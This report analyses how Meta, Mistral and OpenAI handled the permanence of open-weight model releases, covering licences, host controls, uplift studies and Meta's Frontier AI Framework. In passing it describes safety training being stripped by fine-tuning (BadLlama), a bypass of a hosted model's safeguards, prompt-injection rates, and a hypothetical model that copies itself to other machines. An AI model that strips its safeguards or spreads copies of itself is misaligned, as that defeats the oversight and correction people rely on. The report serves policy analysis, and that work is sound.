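# How Meta, Mistral and OpenAI addressed the permanence of open-weight releases, 2023–2025

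## What cannot be undone when model weights are released

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes an AI model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta did this with its Llama models, Mistral AI with Mistral 7B and its successors, and OpenAI with two models named gpt-oss. These releases are permanent. Whatever the developer later learns about the model, it cannot recall the parameters, repair every copy or cut off a particular user. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can do all of these things, though some imperfectly.

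### Weights, and what a release hands over

A language model's weights are a very long list of numbers that governs how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training adjusts them over an enormous number of examples. According to a July 2024 report on open-weight models by NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, the weights hold what the model has learned.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters in a 60.8 GiB file. Training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, but it runs on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 GB. Anyone who downloads the file gets the result of the training run without paying for it.

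Developers usually release the weights without the training data or training code, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, classes most such models as "open-weight" rather than "open source". Llama is one of these, and its licence also restricts use. A developer can instead keep the weights on servers it controls and let people use the model through a chat application, an interface that other software can call (an API), or an API that also lets customers adapt the model. Models offered in these ways are hosted models.

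*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways in which open models differ from closed ones. More people can access open models, customise them further, and run them on their own machines without sending data to anyone. The developer cannot rescind access and has little means of monitoring use. Because the model runs on hardware the developer does not control, a hospital can keep patient records in the building, but it is also harder for the developer to detect abuse.

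Some users benefit from permanence. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers regularly retire old models, which has undermined the reproducibility of research that relied on them. A scientist with a copy of the weights can rerun an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

### The controls that end with a release

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the fullest list of what a host can do after launch. The host can limit who uses the model, how often, with which features and for which applications, or, as a last resort, shut it down completely. All of these measures work because every request passes through a system that the developer or its partner runs.

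Four of a host's powers over a model matter most for open-weight releases. The host can monitor what people ask the model and what it answers, patch the model or the filters around it for every user, refuse a user by closing an account, and withdraw the model by switching it off. *Deployment Corrections* leaves open models such as Llama 2 out of its framework because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes keeping the most capable models off the open market, states that once someone holds a copy, the developer loses each power "with respect to that copy", and the holder can alter the model and pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

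After release, other companies can still have some influence over how a model is used. Many people who use open models rent them from a hosting company, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that such companies know which models they serve and could help a developer with monitoring. NTIA adds that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can receive legal requests. That argument is weaker for a model that needs only 16 GB of memory, because people can run it on their own computers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes identity checks and usage monitoring by distribution platforms and downstream companies as the main controls left after release. The developer can ask for these measures but cannot carry them out itself.

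### A dangerous ability found a month after launch

A developer might test a model, find nothing alarming and launch it. A month later, an outside researcher might show that the model, connected to the right tools, gives an unskilled person real help with a serious cyberattack. O'Brien and colleagues give two reasons why such surprises are plausible. Tests before launch cover only part of what people will try, and people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after launch, for instance by connecting it to new tools.

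If the model is hosted, the developer first searches its records for customers who have already used the ability and closes their accounts. Within hours it can cap the number of requests, switch off the feature that makes the ability usable, or filter the outputs. It can restrict access for everyone except customers it has vetted, such as emergency services. Over the following weeks it retrains the model or improves the filter, tests the result and restores normal service. If no narrower step works, it takes the model off the market.

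Even this developer cannot take back anything the model gave an attacker in March, and records help only if the developer kept them and can pick out the misuse. O'Brien and colleagues expect withdrawal to break customers' products and send some customers to competitors, so a company may hesitate. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, before much depended on it; a month later the decision would have been harder.

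Anthropic launched its hosted model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards, and on 12 June it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from access. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July after training a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

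Anthropic disputed the danger and objected to "recalling" a product available to hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow bypass. It also reported that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The episode is therefore poor evidence about dangerous abilities, but it does show how much control a host has, since the host removed the model from every user at once and brought it back behind a different filter. Users who had done nothing wrong lost it for nearly three weeks, which could not have happened to people running a downloaded model on their own machines.

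If the same discovery comes on 1 April in a released model, the developer has no records of use, so it cannot tell who, if anyone, exploited the ability in March. It can delete the weights from its own page and ask platforms such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, to remove other copies. Removal stops downloads at those addresses, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts it as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but people who saved the file still have it. The developer can also ask hosting companies to add a filter or drop the model, and some may agree.

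The developer can also publish a corrected version, but unlike a company that hosts its own model, it cannot make users switch, and a person who wants the dangerous ability has good reason to keep the old file. Perhaps the most useful remaining step is to warn governments and the makers of vulnerable software so they can prepare for a model that will stay in circulation.

Microsoft's researchers faced a mild form of this problem in April 2024, with a model in which nobody had found a dangerous ability. They published the model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded it in the meantime and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. The deletion came too late after only a few hours, and the developer in the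 example has waited a month.

### Ending a licence and recalling a copy

A developer can legally revoke someone's permission to use a model, but that does not remove the model from the person's disk. Recalling it in practice would mean getting the copies back or disabling them, and nobody has a way to do that with published weights.

Meta may terminate the Llama 2 licence if the user breaches any term, and the user must then "delete and cease use of" the model. The Llama 3.1 licence has the same clause (*Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, 2024). But if the model turned out to have a dangerous ability, this clause would not let Meta end the licence of a firm that had kept to every term.

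Meta would have to know that a user exists before it could enforce its licence against them. NTIA calls such licence restrictions hard to enforce, and Kapoor and colleagues add that malicious users can easily ignore them. Restrictions on access can fail too. Meta limited who could have the first LLaMA model in early 2023, but the weights leaked online by March. When a developer releases weights through a decentralised channel, there is no obvious recipient for a takedown request. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model this way, through BitTorrent, a protocol in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another.

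OpenAI gave up more of its legal right to withdraw its model than Meta did. It released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*, a reference copy of the text, contains a copyright licence that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", subject to its terms. The difference from Meta's licence could matter to a company that sells a service built on the model, because the company can be identified and has something to lose in court. It makes little difference to an anonymous attacker who has saved a copy of the weights.

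### Why fine-tuning matters

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples. It takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch, and it is one of the main reasons people want open weights. Developers use it to adapt a model to a language with few speakers, legal drafting or medical notes.

Further training can also remove a model's safeguards. Before release, developers commonly train a model to refuse harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but may leave the underlying knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues note that the most common method, training on human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing its ability to produce them. NTIA and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* agree that anyone who holds the weights can train the model further until it no longer refuses. NTIA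 adds that this person can then distribute the altered model to others.

Hosted models have the same weakness in a milder form. Users can sometimes get around their refusals with prompts, and some hosts sell fine-tuning services that customers can use to remove the refusals. But the host can withdraw a customer's fine-tuned version or stop offering the service. A developer that has published its weights has, in effect, also published the version that does not refuse, so a test of the model's default behaviour covers only one of the versions people will use.

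One partial defence, available only before release, is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful material from the training data can prevent adversarial fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

### Four questions to put to each statement

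A developer can mention permanence in passing, or it can let permanence decide whether a model goes out. Four questions separate these cases.

1. Did the developer name permanence? General talk of misuse does not count, and neither does the word "irrevocable" in a licence, which concerns legal rights. OpenAI meets this test in the gpt-oss model card, where it acknowledges that it could not revoke access after release.

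2. Did the developer weigh permanence as a cost? A company can state the fact and move on, or present it purely as an advantage to customers, who need not fear losing the model. To weigh it as a cost is to set it against the benefits of release, so that a worse possible harm makes the case for publishing weaker.

3. Did permanence change what the developer did before release? *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws the connection directly: because the release is irreversible, every action before it matters more. Tests on a model without its refusals would be a sign of such a change, as would a staged release, in which progressively larger groups get access. Work that the developer would have done for a hosted model anyway would not. Companies seldom publish what they would otherwise have done, so the evidence here is often indirect.

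4. Could permanence have stopped the release? For a yes, there must be some finding that would have kept the weights private, and someone with the authority to act on it. A release that went ahead does not settle the matter, because the tests may simply have come out well. It helps a great deal if the developer described the finding before it ran the tests.

### Dates

Four releases and one policy document mark out the period.

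- 18 July 2023: Llama 2. Meta (2023) put this release date at the head of the licence.
- 27 September 2023: Mistral 7B, Mistral AI's first model.
- July 2024: Llama 3.1, from Meta.
- February 2025: Meta's Frontier AI Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks from its most capable models.
- 5 August 2025: gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019.

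## Meta's case for open release in 2023 and 2024

After the first LLaMA model leaked, Meta sent takedown requests to sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, according to OpenUK's *Meta and Microsoft Unveil the Next Generation of ‘Llama’* (2023). In July 2023 Meta itself published Llama 2 for research and commercial use. A year later it published Llama 3.1, a far stronger model, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the practice in a public letter.

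### Why Meta published Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and in two versions of each size. The pretrained version was trained only to continue text. Llama 2-Chat was trained further to hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests.

In its announcement, Meta argued that open release would give businesses, start-ups and researchers tools they would struggle to build themselves. It had already received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA model. Meta also claimed that openness was safer because developers and researchers could "stress test" the models and solve problems fast, "as a community", while Meta's own teams learned from their findings and fixed vulnerabilities.

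The technical paper *Llama 2* by Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) also argued that open release would spread expertise beyond a few large firms and save other companies from repeating the training, which had taken 3.3 million GPU hours and emitted an estimated 539 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which Meta offset. The researchers believed that open release, "when done safely, will be a net benefit to society".

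In *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, Confino (2023) contrasted Meta's decision with that of OpenAI, which used to publish its models but had come to regard the practice as "just not wise".

Meta did not mention in the Llama 2 announcement, or in the paper's section on release strategy, that it could not take the weights back. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that some users have bad intentions and might look for information about bioterrorism or cybercrime. They responded that they had tuned the models to avoid these topics, and they promised to keep tuning them and release updated versions. Those updates help only users who adopt them, because anyone can keep the July 2023 version.

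### What Meta tested before it released Llama 2

Before the release, more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights, took part in red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Touvron and colleagues counted how many prompts per person per hour drew a response that broke Meta's rules. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attack and retraining. Raters also judged the chat models' answers to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts.

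Some testers examined whether the models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues report that the findings were "marginal and were mitigated", without giving figures. If the mitigation was further training, as it was for the other red-team findings, anyone with the weights could undo it with more training.

Most of this work measured how reliably the chat models refused. That measure suits a company that will run the model itself, but Meta also released pretrained models that had never been trained to refuse, and Touvron and colleagues warned users to be "particularly cautious" with them. A pretrained model works poorly as an assistant, so an attacker might prefer the chat version with its refusals removed. In October 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* that they had undone the safety training of the 13-billion-parameter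 chat model for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities.

Meta also trained a version with 34 billion parameters but delayed its release because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. The delay is better evidence of care than anything in the announcement, though a careful company might also have delayed a hosted model for the same reason, and Meta did not link the delay to the permanence of open release.

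### The use policy after release

Once the weights were public, Meta could control users only through its licence and an acceptable use policy, which prohibited unlawful and military uses. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and that a single outdated American model hardly mattered compared with China's investment in AI.

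That second reply may well be correct, since the researchers could have started from another model. But Meta had no way to end the breach, as a host could have done by closing the account, so it needed to argue that the breach did little harm.

### Clegg's argument from weak models

The day after Llama 2 came out, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told BBC radio that the hype about AI had run ahead of the technology (The Irish Times, *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'*, 2023). He argued that warnings about human extinction concerned hypothetical systems that could think for themselves and reproduce, and that the models Meta was publishing were "far, far, far short of that" and in many ways "quite stupid". He was responding in part to Wendy Hall, co-chair of the British government's AI review, who had compared the release to giving people a template for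 a nuclear bomb. Fortune (2023) later wrote that a large part of his approach was to play down both the risks and the abilities of AI.

Clegg did not frame his point in terms of permanence, but it implies that being unable to recall a model matters little if the model can do little harm.

This argument applies only to the model as it stood in July 2023, and people can add tools and training to a published model afterwards. It also stops holding as models improve. By July 2024 Meta described its largest model as comparable in quality to GPT-4, then one of the leading closed models. Clegg's hypothetical systems still did not exist, but Meta could no longer defend open release on the grounds that its models were stupid.

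### The uplift studies of Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters and took almost fifty times as much computation to train as the largest Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, contains two studies of uplift, which Meta defined as the risk a new technology adds compared with existing ones such as web search. Both studies used the internet alone as the baseline. In the cyberattack study, the same people worked first without a Llama model and then with one, while the chemical and biological study compared separate teams.

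Sixty-two Meta employees volunteered for the cyberattack study. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. In the first stage, each volunteer spent an hour attacking a simulated target without a language model. In the second, they spent an hour attacking a different target of similar difficulty with the help of the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta divided an attack into phases, such as mapping the network, finding a weakness, exploiting it and gaining higher privileges, and recorded how many phases each person completed and how long each phase took.

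*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that novices using the model completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each. Experts using it completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished all the phases, even with the model.

The 22% gain was not statistically significant, which can mean that the model helped nobody or that the study was too small to detect the help. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their design could detect only large effects. They also note that everyone worked without the model first, so the volunteers may have carried over what they learned, which would make the model look more useful than it was. Some volunteers ran short of time in the second stage or did not like to interrupt the model's long answers, which would make it look less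 useful. The study is fair evidence that the model did not turn novices into competent attackers within an hour, but much weaker evidence against a modest benefit.

In the chemical and biological study, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal scientific training, while others had some training and practical experience. Control teams used the internet, and the rest also had Llama 3 models that could search the web, run code and retrieve passages from hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts then scored each plan on acquiring the agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it, using criteria such as scientific accuracy and the chance of avoiding detection.

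Meta found no significant uplift, whether it pooled the results or separated them by model or by type of weapon. It concluded that there was "a low risk" that release would increase the danger of such attacks. The paper mentions a preliminary study and a calculation showing that the sample was large enough, but it does not give the number of teams or their scores, so readers cannot tell how small an effect the study could have detected.

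The result fit other evidence from 2024. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review published that December, found that every study comparing language models to internet access had reported a non-significant increase in risk. It also noted that attackers need more than access to biological knowledge.

#### What the testers could not do

Testers in the chemical and biological study had search, retrieval and code execution, while those in the cyber study had a chat interface. Neither study gave testers a model that Meta had fine-tuned for the harmful task or let them fine-tune one themselves. Wan and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in a related test, where Llama models tried to carry out a ransomware attack unaided. The models could map a network but failed to exploit anything across 85 runs. The researchers wrote that a malicious user who put work into fine-tuning, better prompts or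 additional tools might do better.

Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune them, so the tests covered the model Meta shipped but left out many of the models people could make from it.

Meta had a "helpful-only" version of Llama 3 without the usual safety tuning. Wan and colleagues used it to test whether the model could run spear-phishing campaigns, in which an attacker writes personal messages to trick a particular victim, because refusals would have interfered with measuring what the model could do. This version comes close to what an attacker with the weights would have. The test goes further than the Llama 2 tests, although removing safety tuning reduces refusals without adding any skill. Wan and colleagues do not describe using such a version in the study with human volunteers.

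The helpful-only model was moderately persuasive. Human graders gave the 405-billion-parameter version an average of 2.62 out of 5, compared with 2.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and 1.53 for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. The test was small, with only four graders and ten test cases per model. Wan and colleagues concluded that the Llama models were unlikely to pose a greater risk to third parties than alternatives the public could already use.

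That comparison measures only the abilities of a published model and a hosted one. If a criminal used GPT-4 Turbo for phishing, OpenAI could find the account and close it. Meta could not do the same to someone running Llama at home, so equal scores do not mean equal risk. The comparison with Mixtral is fairer because Mistral had also published that model.

#### Guardrails that users may leave out

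Alongside the model, Meta published Llama Guard 3, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks harmful ones. Meta found that it cut violations by 65% on average. When it checked both requests and answers in English, it cut violations by 86% but roughly doubled the number of harmless requests refused by mistake. Wan and colleagues recommended it to cloud providers and described what "benign" hosts could do with it.

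Llama Guard restores some of the ability to make corrections after release, which Meta gave up by publishing Llama's weights. Meta can improve the filter later, and companies that host Llama for customers can choose to install the new version without changing the model. However, attackers who run their own copy will not install the filter, and the uplift studies were about these attackers.

### Zuckerberg's letter of 23 July 2024

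Zuckerberg published the letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, on the day Meta released Llama 3.1. He predicted that AI would develop as operating systems had, with the free Linux overtaking the closed versions of Unix. He then argued that open models were good for developers, for Meta and for the world. He wrote that Meta's business does not depend on selling access to models, so giving them away does not undercut its revenue.

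TIME reported Zuckerberg's argument that closed providers earn their money from access, which may explain both their warnings about open models and their lobbying. The point is fair, but Meta had a commercial interest too. Zuckerberg wrote that he did not want his company to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had long depended on Apple's rules for mobile apps. TIME also noted the complaint that Llama's restrictions on use fall short of open-source principles.

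Zuckerberg divided the dangers into unintentional harm, where a system does damage its operator did not want, and intentional harm, where somebody sets out to misuse it. His everyday example of unintentional harm was bad health advice, but he also included models that replicate themselves or pursue a goal to humanity's detriment. He expected open models to be significantly safer against unintentional harm because many people can examine them. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, interpreted this claim as extending to scenarios in which humans lose control of AI.

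#### One fact, counted once

Zuckerberg wrote in the letter that many organisations want models they can run and control themselves, and do not want a provider that can change the model, alter the terms or "stop serving them entirely". This describes the permanence of published weights from the customer's side, but he never mentioned that the weights cannot be recalled.

The permanence of open weights is a benefit, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 showed. A hospital or an army may reasonably want assurance that a model will remain available before it builds anything important on it.

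Meta can assure a hospital that nobody can withdraw its model only because Meta cannot control downloaded copies. For the same reason, Meta cannot withdraw the model from an attacker. Zuckerberg presented this permanence as a benefit to developers but did not address it when he discussed safety.

Zuckerberg could have replied that permanence benefits a great many users every day but does harm only if the model proves dangerous, and Meta's studies suggested that Llama 3.1 was not. A company could accept that trade-off. But his letter did not weigh the benefit against the risk, so it did not say how dangerous a model would have to be before the risk outweighed the guarantee that customers could keep it.

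A hosted service can offer some of the same security, for example through a contract that promises a fixed version for a number of years. The host can still act in an emergency, but the customer is exposed to that power and to the host's bankruptcy, so the contract offers less security than a downloaded copy.

#### Who installs the repair

Meta took its argument for scrutiny from software security. Zuckerberg claimed that open-source software has historically been more secure because more people can look for faults in it. But after people find a fault in software, somebody must still write a correction, publish it and get users to install it.

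Web server owners usually want security fixes because the flaws let attackers into their own machines. Some of Llama 3.1's weaknesses are similar. About 22% of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads, worked on the 405-billion-parameter version, and it often suggested insecure code. Both problems hurt a company that builds a product on the model, so it will want to install Prompt Guard or Code Shield, two filters Meta published to catch them. For these weaknesses, the argument from scrutiny works about as well as it does for Linux.

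Wan and colleagues treated these as risks to application developers, separate from risks to third parties such as phishing and hacking. With third-party risks, the person holding a copy of the model may not want it repaired. If outsiders discover that a model can help somebody attack a power station, the victim would want that ability removed, but the person holding the copy may want to keep it. Publishing the discovery would then leave the copy unrepaired, and might even show other attackers what to try.

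Knowing about an attack is still useful, because defenders can prepare for it and the developer can build the next model differently. *BadLlama*, for example, showed how cheaply refusals could be removed from Llama 2. Outside researchers could demonstrate this because they had the weights. The finding can inform future releases, but it didn't change the copies of Llama 2 already on people's computers.

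Self-replication fits poorly under unintentional harm for the same reason. Suppose outside researchers discovered, months after publication, that a model tended to copy itself to other machines. A host could shut the model down while it investigated, but if the weights had been published, every operator would have to notice the warning and act on it. A hosted model would also have to get its weights out of the developer's computers before it could spread, while a published model's weights are already available for download.

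Meta had little reason in July 2024 to fear this from Llama 3.1, which could not break into a test machine. The general claim is weaker, because openness helps people find this kind of fault but also makes it harder to contain. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how likely outsiders are to find something the developer missed, and how much damage the copies already downloaded could do in the meantime.

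Developers could get part of the benefit of open release by letting selected outsiders examine the weights first. Meta restricted access to the first LLaMA model, but its weights leaked. A staged release therefore gives developers more time, but they may still lose the choice of whether to release the weights more widely.

#### Small attackers and large defenders

Zuckerberg argued that models learn from information already on the internet, so the question about intentional harm is whether a model helps an attacker more than a search engine would. This is the marginal risk argument, and the uplift studies followed the same logic.

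Mark Zuckerberg accepted that individuals might at some point use AI to create new harms from public information. His answer was a balance of power. He argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check small attackers. Meta already protected its social networks this way, using large AI systems against scammers with smaller ones.

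This argument is persuasive for spam and fake accounts, because the defender's systems face the attack directly and can improve every week. Permanence may help the defender a little, because the attacker's downloaded model can improve only through tools and fine-tuning, while the defender can switch to stronger models.

The argument is much weaker where more computing power does not stop the attack. A government with a thousand times an attacker's computing power still needs time to make and distribute a vaccine, and a water company may run old software that nobody can replace quickly. In such cases the attacker needs to succeed only once. Zuckerberg did not separate harms that defenders can block at scale from harms they can only clean up afterwards, and the power to withdraw a model would matter most for the second kind.

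#### Stolen models

Zuckerberg also addressed the objection that open release hands American technology to China. He argued that closed models would not prevent this, because foreign governments are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies do not protect their files well enough to stop a determined thief. He therefore thought closed models would leave the strongest systems with a few large companies and America's adversaries, and shut out universities and small firms.

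This is the letter's best answer to the problem of permanence, although he did not present it as one. A developer that keeps its model private can withdraw it only as long as nobody steals it, because a stolen copy can't be recalled any more than a published one can. The choice between hosted and open models is therefore partly about whether to risk losing control of a model or to give it up for certain.

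Still, publication gives a model to everybody, whereas theft gives it to one intelligence service that has reasons to keep it secret. Even if the Chinese state could steal the weights, a lone criminal usually could not break into Meta. If companies protect their weights badly, one obvious response is to protect them better, which would be worth doing whatever they decided about publication.

### When Zuckerberg would withhold a model

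Zuckerberg's support for open release in 2024 was conditional. In January he told The Verge, a technology news site, that Meta would lean towards open source as long as that was the safe and responsible thing to do. He went further in April, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not publish a model if its abilities changed qualitatively and Meta felt that publishing it would be irresponsible.

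Patel asked Zuckerberg what sort of change he had in mind. Zuckerberg found this hard to answer in the abstract. Any product can show bad behaviour, he replied, and Meta had put a lot of work into stopping Llama 2 from helping people commit violent acts. He cared about whether the company could mitigate a behaviour once it had appeared. He thought there were too many possible harms to list in advance, and compared the problem with the many kinds of harmful content Meta deals with on social media.

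Facebook's moderators can respond to a new kind of scam after it appears because Facebook runs on Meta's servers. Once Meta publishes a model's weights, it can reliably mitigate only behaviours that showed up before publication, and users may undo even those mitigations. If harms are hard to list in advance and copies are impossible to correct afterwards, Zuckerberg's condition gives a reason to be more cautious with an open model than with a social network, though he did not draw that conclusion in the interview.

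Zuckerberg's remarks showed that there were limits to what Meta would release openly, and that he regarded the decision as Meta's to make for each model. He did not specify which test results would lead Meta to withhold a model, or who inside the company could insist on withholding it. Meta first put thresholds in writing in February 2025, in its Frontier AI Framework. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta needed to be careful in choosing what to release (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

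## Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025

In 2024 Zuckerberg accepted that Meta might one day have to withhold a model, but he did not say what would make it do so. At the AI summit in Seoul that May, Meta and fifteen other companies made safety commitments, including to identify risks they would find intolerable. On 3 February 2025, shortly before the next summit, in France, Meta published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework. The framework sorts Meta's models into three levels of risk and attaches an action to each, which for the middle level is "Do not release" (Meta, 2025).

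### From a planned model to a decision

The Framework applies to Meta's most advanced models. Staff first set out a planned model's intended capabilities, expected benefits and computing needs. They then pick a "reference class" of existing models, from Meta or elsewhere, that they expect it to resemble. Meta compares the new model with this class throughout training to decide which further tests the model needs. If Meta expects a model to go well beyond anything available, it also looks for new dangers in advance.

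In that search, called threat modelling, Meta's experts, with outsiders where relevant, start from a catastrophe and ask how an attacker might use a model to cause it. They record each answer as a "threat scenario". In one scenario, small groups with low or moderate skill reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures in biology. In another, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular, well-protected software that human experts would need a month or more to find. Meta then lists the abilities a model would need for each scenario, such as reproducing a complete laboratory protocol. It publishes examples of these abilities but withholds the detailed steps.

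Testers look for the abilities in an early version of the model. Training continues if the model lacks them. If it has them, testers examine whether it could carry out the scenario, and they may run uplift studies like the ones Meta ran on Llama 3.1. They usually repeat the tests towards the end of training. Meta has no fixed set of tests because it considers evaluating AI models a young science.

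Research or product teams review the "residual risk", which is the risk that remains after Meta has added its safeguards. A leadership team then asks for more testing or more safeguards, or approves the release. Meta did not name the team's members, and the Framework includes no outside body that could overrule them.

### The three risk levels

| Level | What the model does | Action | Security | What Meta does next |
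|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | It would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment | "Stop development" | Only a small number of experts have access, with protection against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | Meta tries to reduce the risk to moderate and investigates whether other barriers to the catastrophe remain. If none do, it develops the model no further until it has adequate mitigations |
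| High | It gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable anyone to carry one out | "Do not release" | Only a core research team has access, with protection against hacking and theft | Meta adds mitigations to reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate | It would not give significant uplift towards a threat scenario | "Release" | Measures depend on the release strategy | Mitigations depend on the test results and the release strategy |

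Meta can lower a model's critical rating without changing the model. If it finds that other barriers remain between the scenario and the catastrophe, it adds them to the Framework as new scenarios and rates the model again. This is reasonable if the barriers are real. For example, a person who can write out a recipe for a pathogen may still be unable to grow it.

The line between high and moderate risk decides whether Meta may publish the weights, and it depends on the word "significant", for which Meta gives no number. In a footnote, Meta explains that the science of evaluation cannot yet provide "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift", so experts deliberate and senior managers approve the final assessment. Even if the 22% gain for novices in the Llama 3.1 cyberattack study had been statistically solid, nobody could have used the Framework to determine whether it was too large.

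Meta also widened the baseline for measuring uplift beyond the internet. In the Framework's glossary, the control group in an uplift study has "textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". This makes uplift harder to find, because the baseline now includes every model that Meta or other companies have already published.

"Uniquely enable", in the critical level at the top of the table, has a similar effect. Meta defines it to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. If a new model and a rival's model could both carry out a threat scenario, the new model is therefore not critical. It does not fit the high level either, since that level covers only models that do not enable any scenario. Its uplift over the rival might be small, which would suggest a moderate rating and therefore release. The text leaves it to Meta's staff to decide whether to be more cautious.

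### Which harms count

Meta considers only outcomes that meet all four of its criteria:

- Plausible: Meta can identify a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- Catastrophic: the outcome would have large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects.
- Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome, at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost, using existing tools and resources.
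- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the catastrophic impact at once, or it would be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The last criterion concerns whether anyone can remedy a harm, not whether Meta can withdraw the model that caused it. If a hosted model helped someone start an epidemic, Meta could switch the model off, but the epidemic would continue. Conversely, a published model might make it cheap to blackmail people with forged evidence. This harm would probably not meet the criterion, because the damage builds slowly and the police can help victims one at a time. But nobody could switch off the model, and a harm that people can remedy in any given month may become very large over ten years. The Framework has no criterion that covers this kind of harm.

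The framework covers only two kinds of danger: cyberattacks, including large-scale fraud, and chemical and biological weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compared Meta's policy with those of eleven other companies. Eight of the eleven also covered either automated AI research or loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Meta chose a narrower scope to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes instead of spreading its effort over theoretical risks. It did not include self-replicating models, which Zuckerberg had raised in his 2024 letter, among the outcomes it would test for.

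### Open release, enhancement and benefits

In the Framework, Meta wrote that it intended to continue releasing models openly, partly because outside researchers could then assess the models' abilities independently. In the announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, the company called open-sourcing AI "not optional" and essential to America's technological lead.

Meta uses the word "release" for three arrangements. In a closed deployment, the model stays inside Meta or its products. In a limited release, selected outside partners receive it. In a full release, Meta publishes the weights for open research and development. The same three risk levels apply to all three arrangements, although Meta cannot reverse a full release.

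The Framework does have one mechanism that could lead Meta to treat open-weight releases differently. In section 4, Meta commits to testing whether risks will stay within its thresholds under the planned form of release. The same model might therefore count as moderate risk inside WhatsApp, where Meta can filter its answers, and high risk as a download. A cautious company could use this rule to hold open weights to a stricter standard without mentioning permanence.

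The standard's strictness in practice depends on which version of the model Meta tests. Under Section 4, testers must account for the tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in steps and run other programs) in "the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use to enhance the model. They must also consider whether an ability such as automated AI research would make enhancement easier, and they may consider what an attack would cost and whether the attacker could get materials or a laboratory. This testing goes beyond that of the Llama 3.1 cyberattack study, which used a chat interface.

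The Framework's tests cover only the tools available at the time of testing, but people will be able to use a published copy of the model with later tools. Section 4 mentions fine-tuning only as a way for Meta to make a model safer. Fine-tuning by an attacker would fit naturally under "enhance", and Meta may have included it, but the Framework does not require Meta to do so.

Meta's other examples of mitigations are misuse filters and response protocols, sanctions screening and "geogating" (blocking access by location), and staged release "to prepare the external ecosystem". Screening works only at download, and filters work only where users install them. Staged release fits open weights best because it gives defenders time to prepare before the model reaches everyone, though Meta did not spell out that reasoning.

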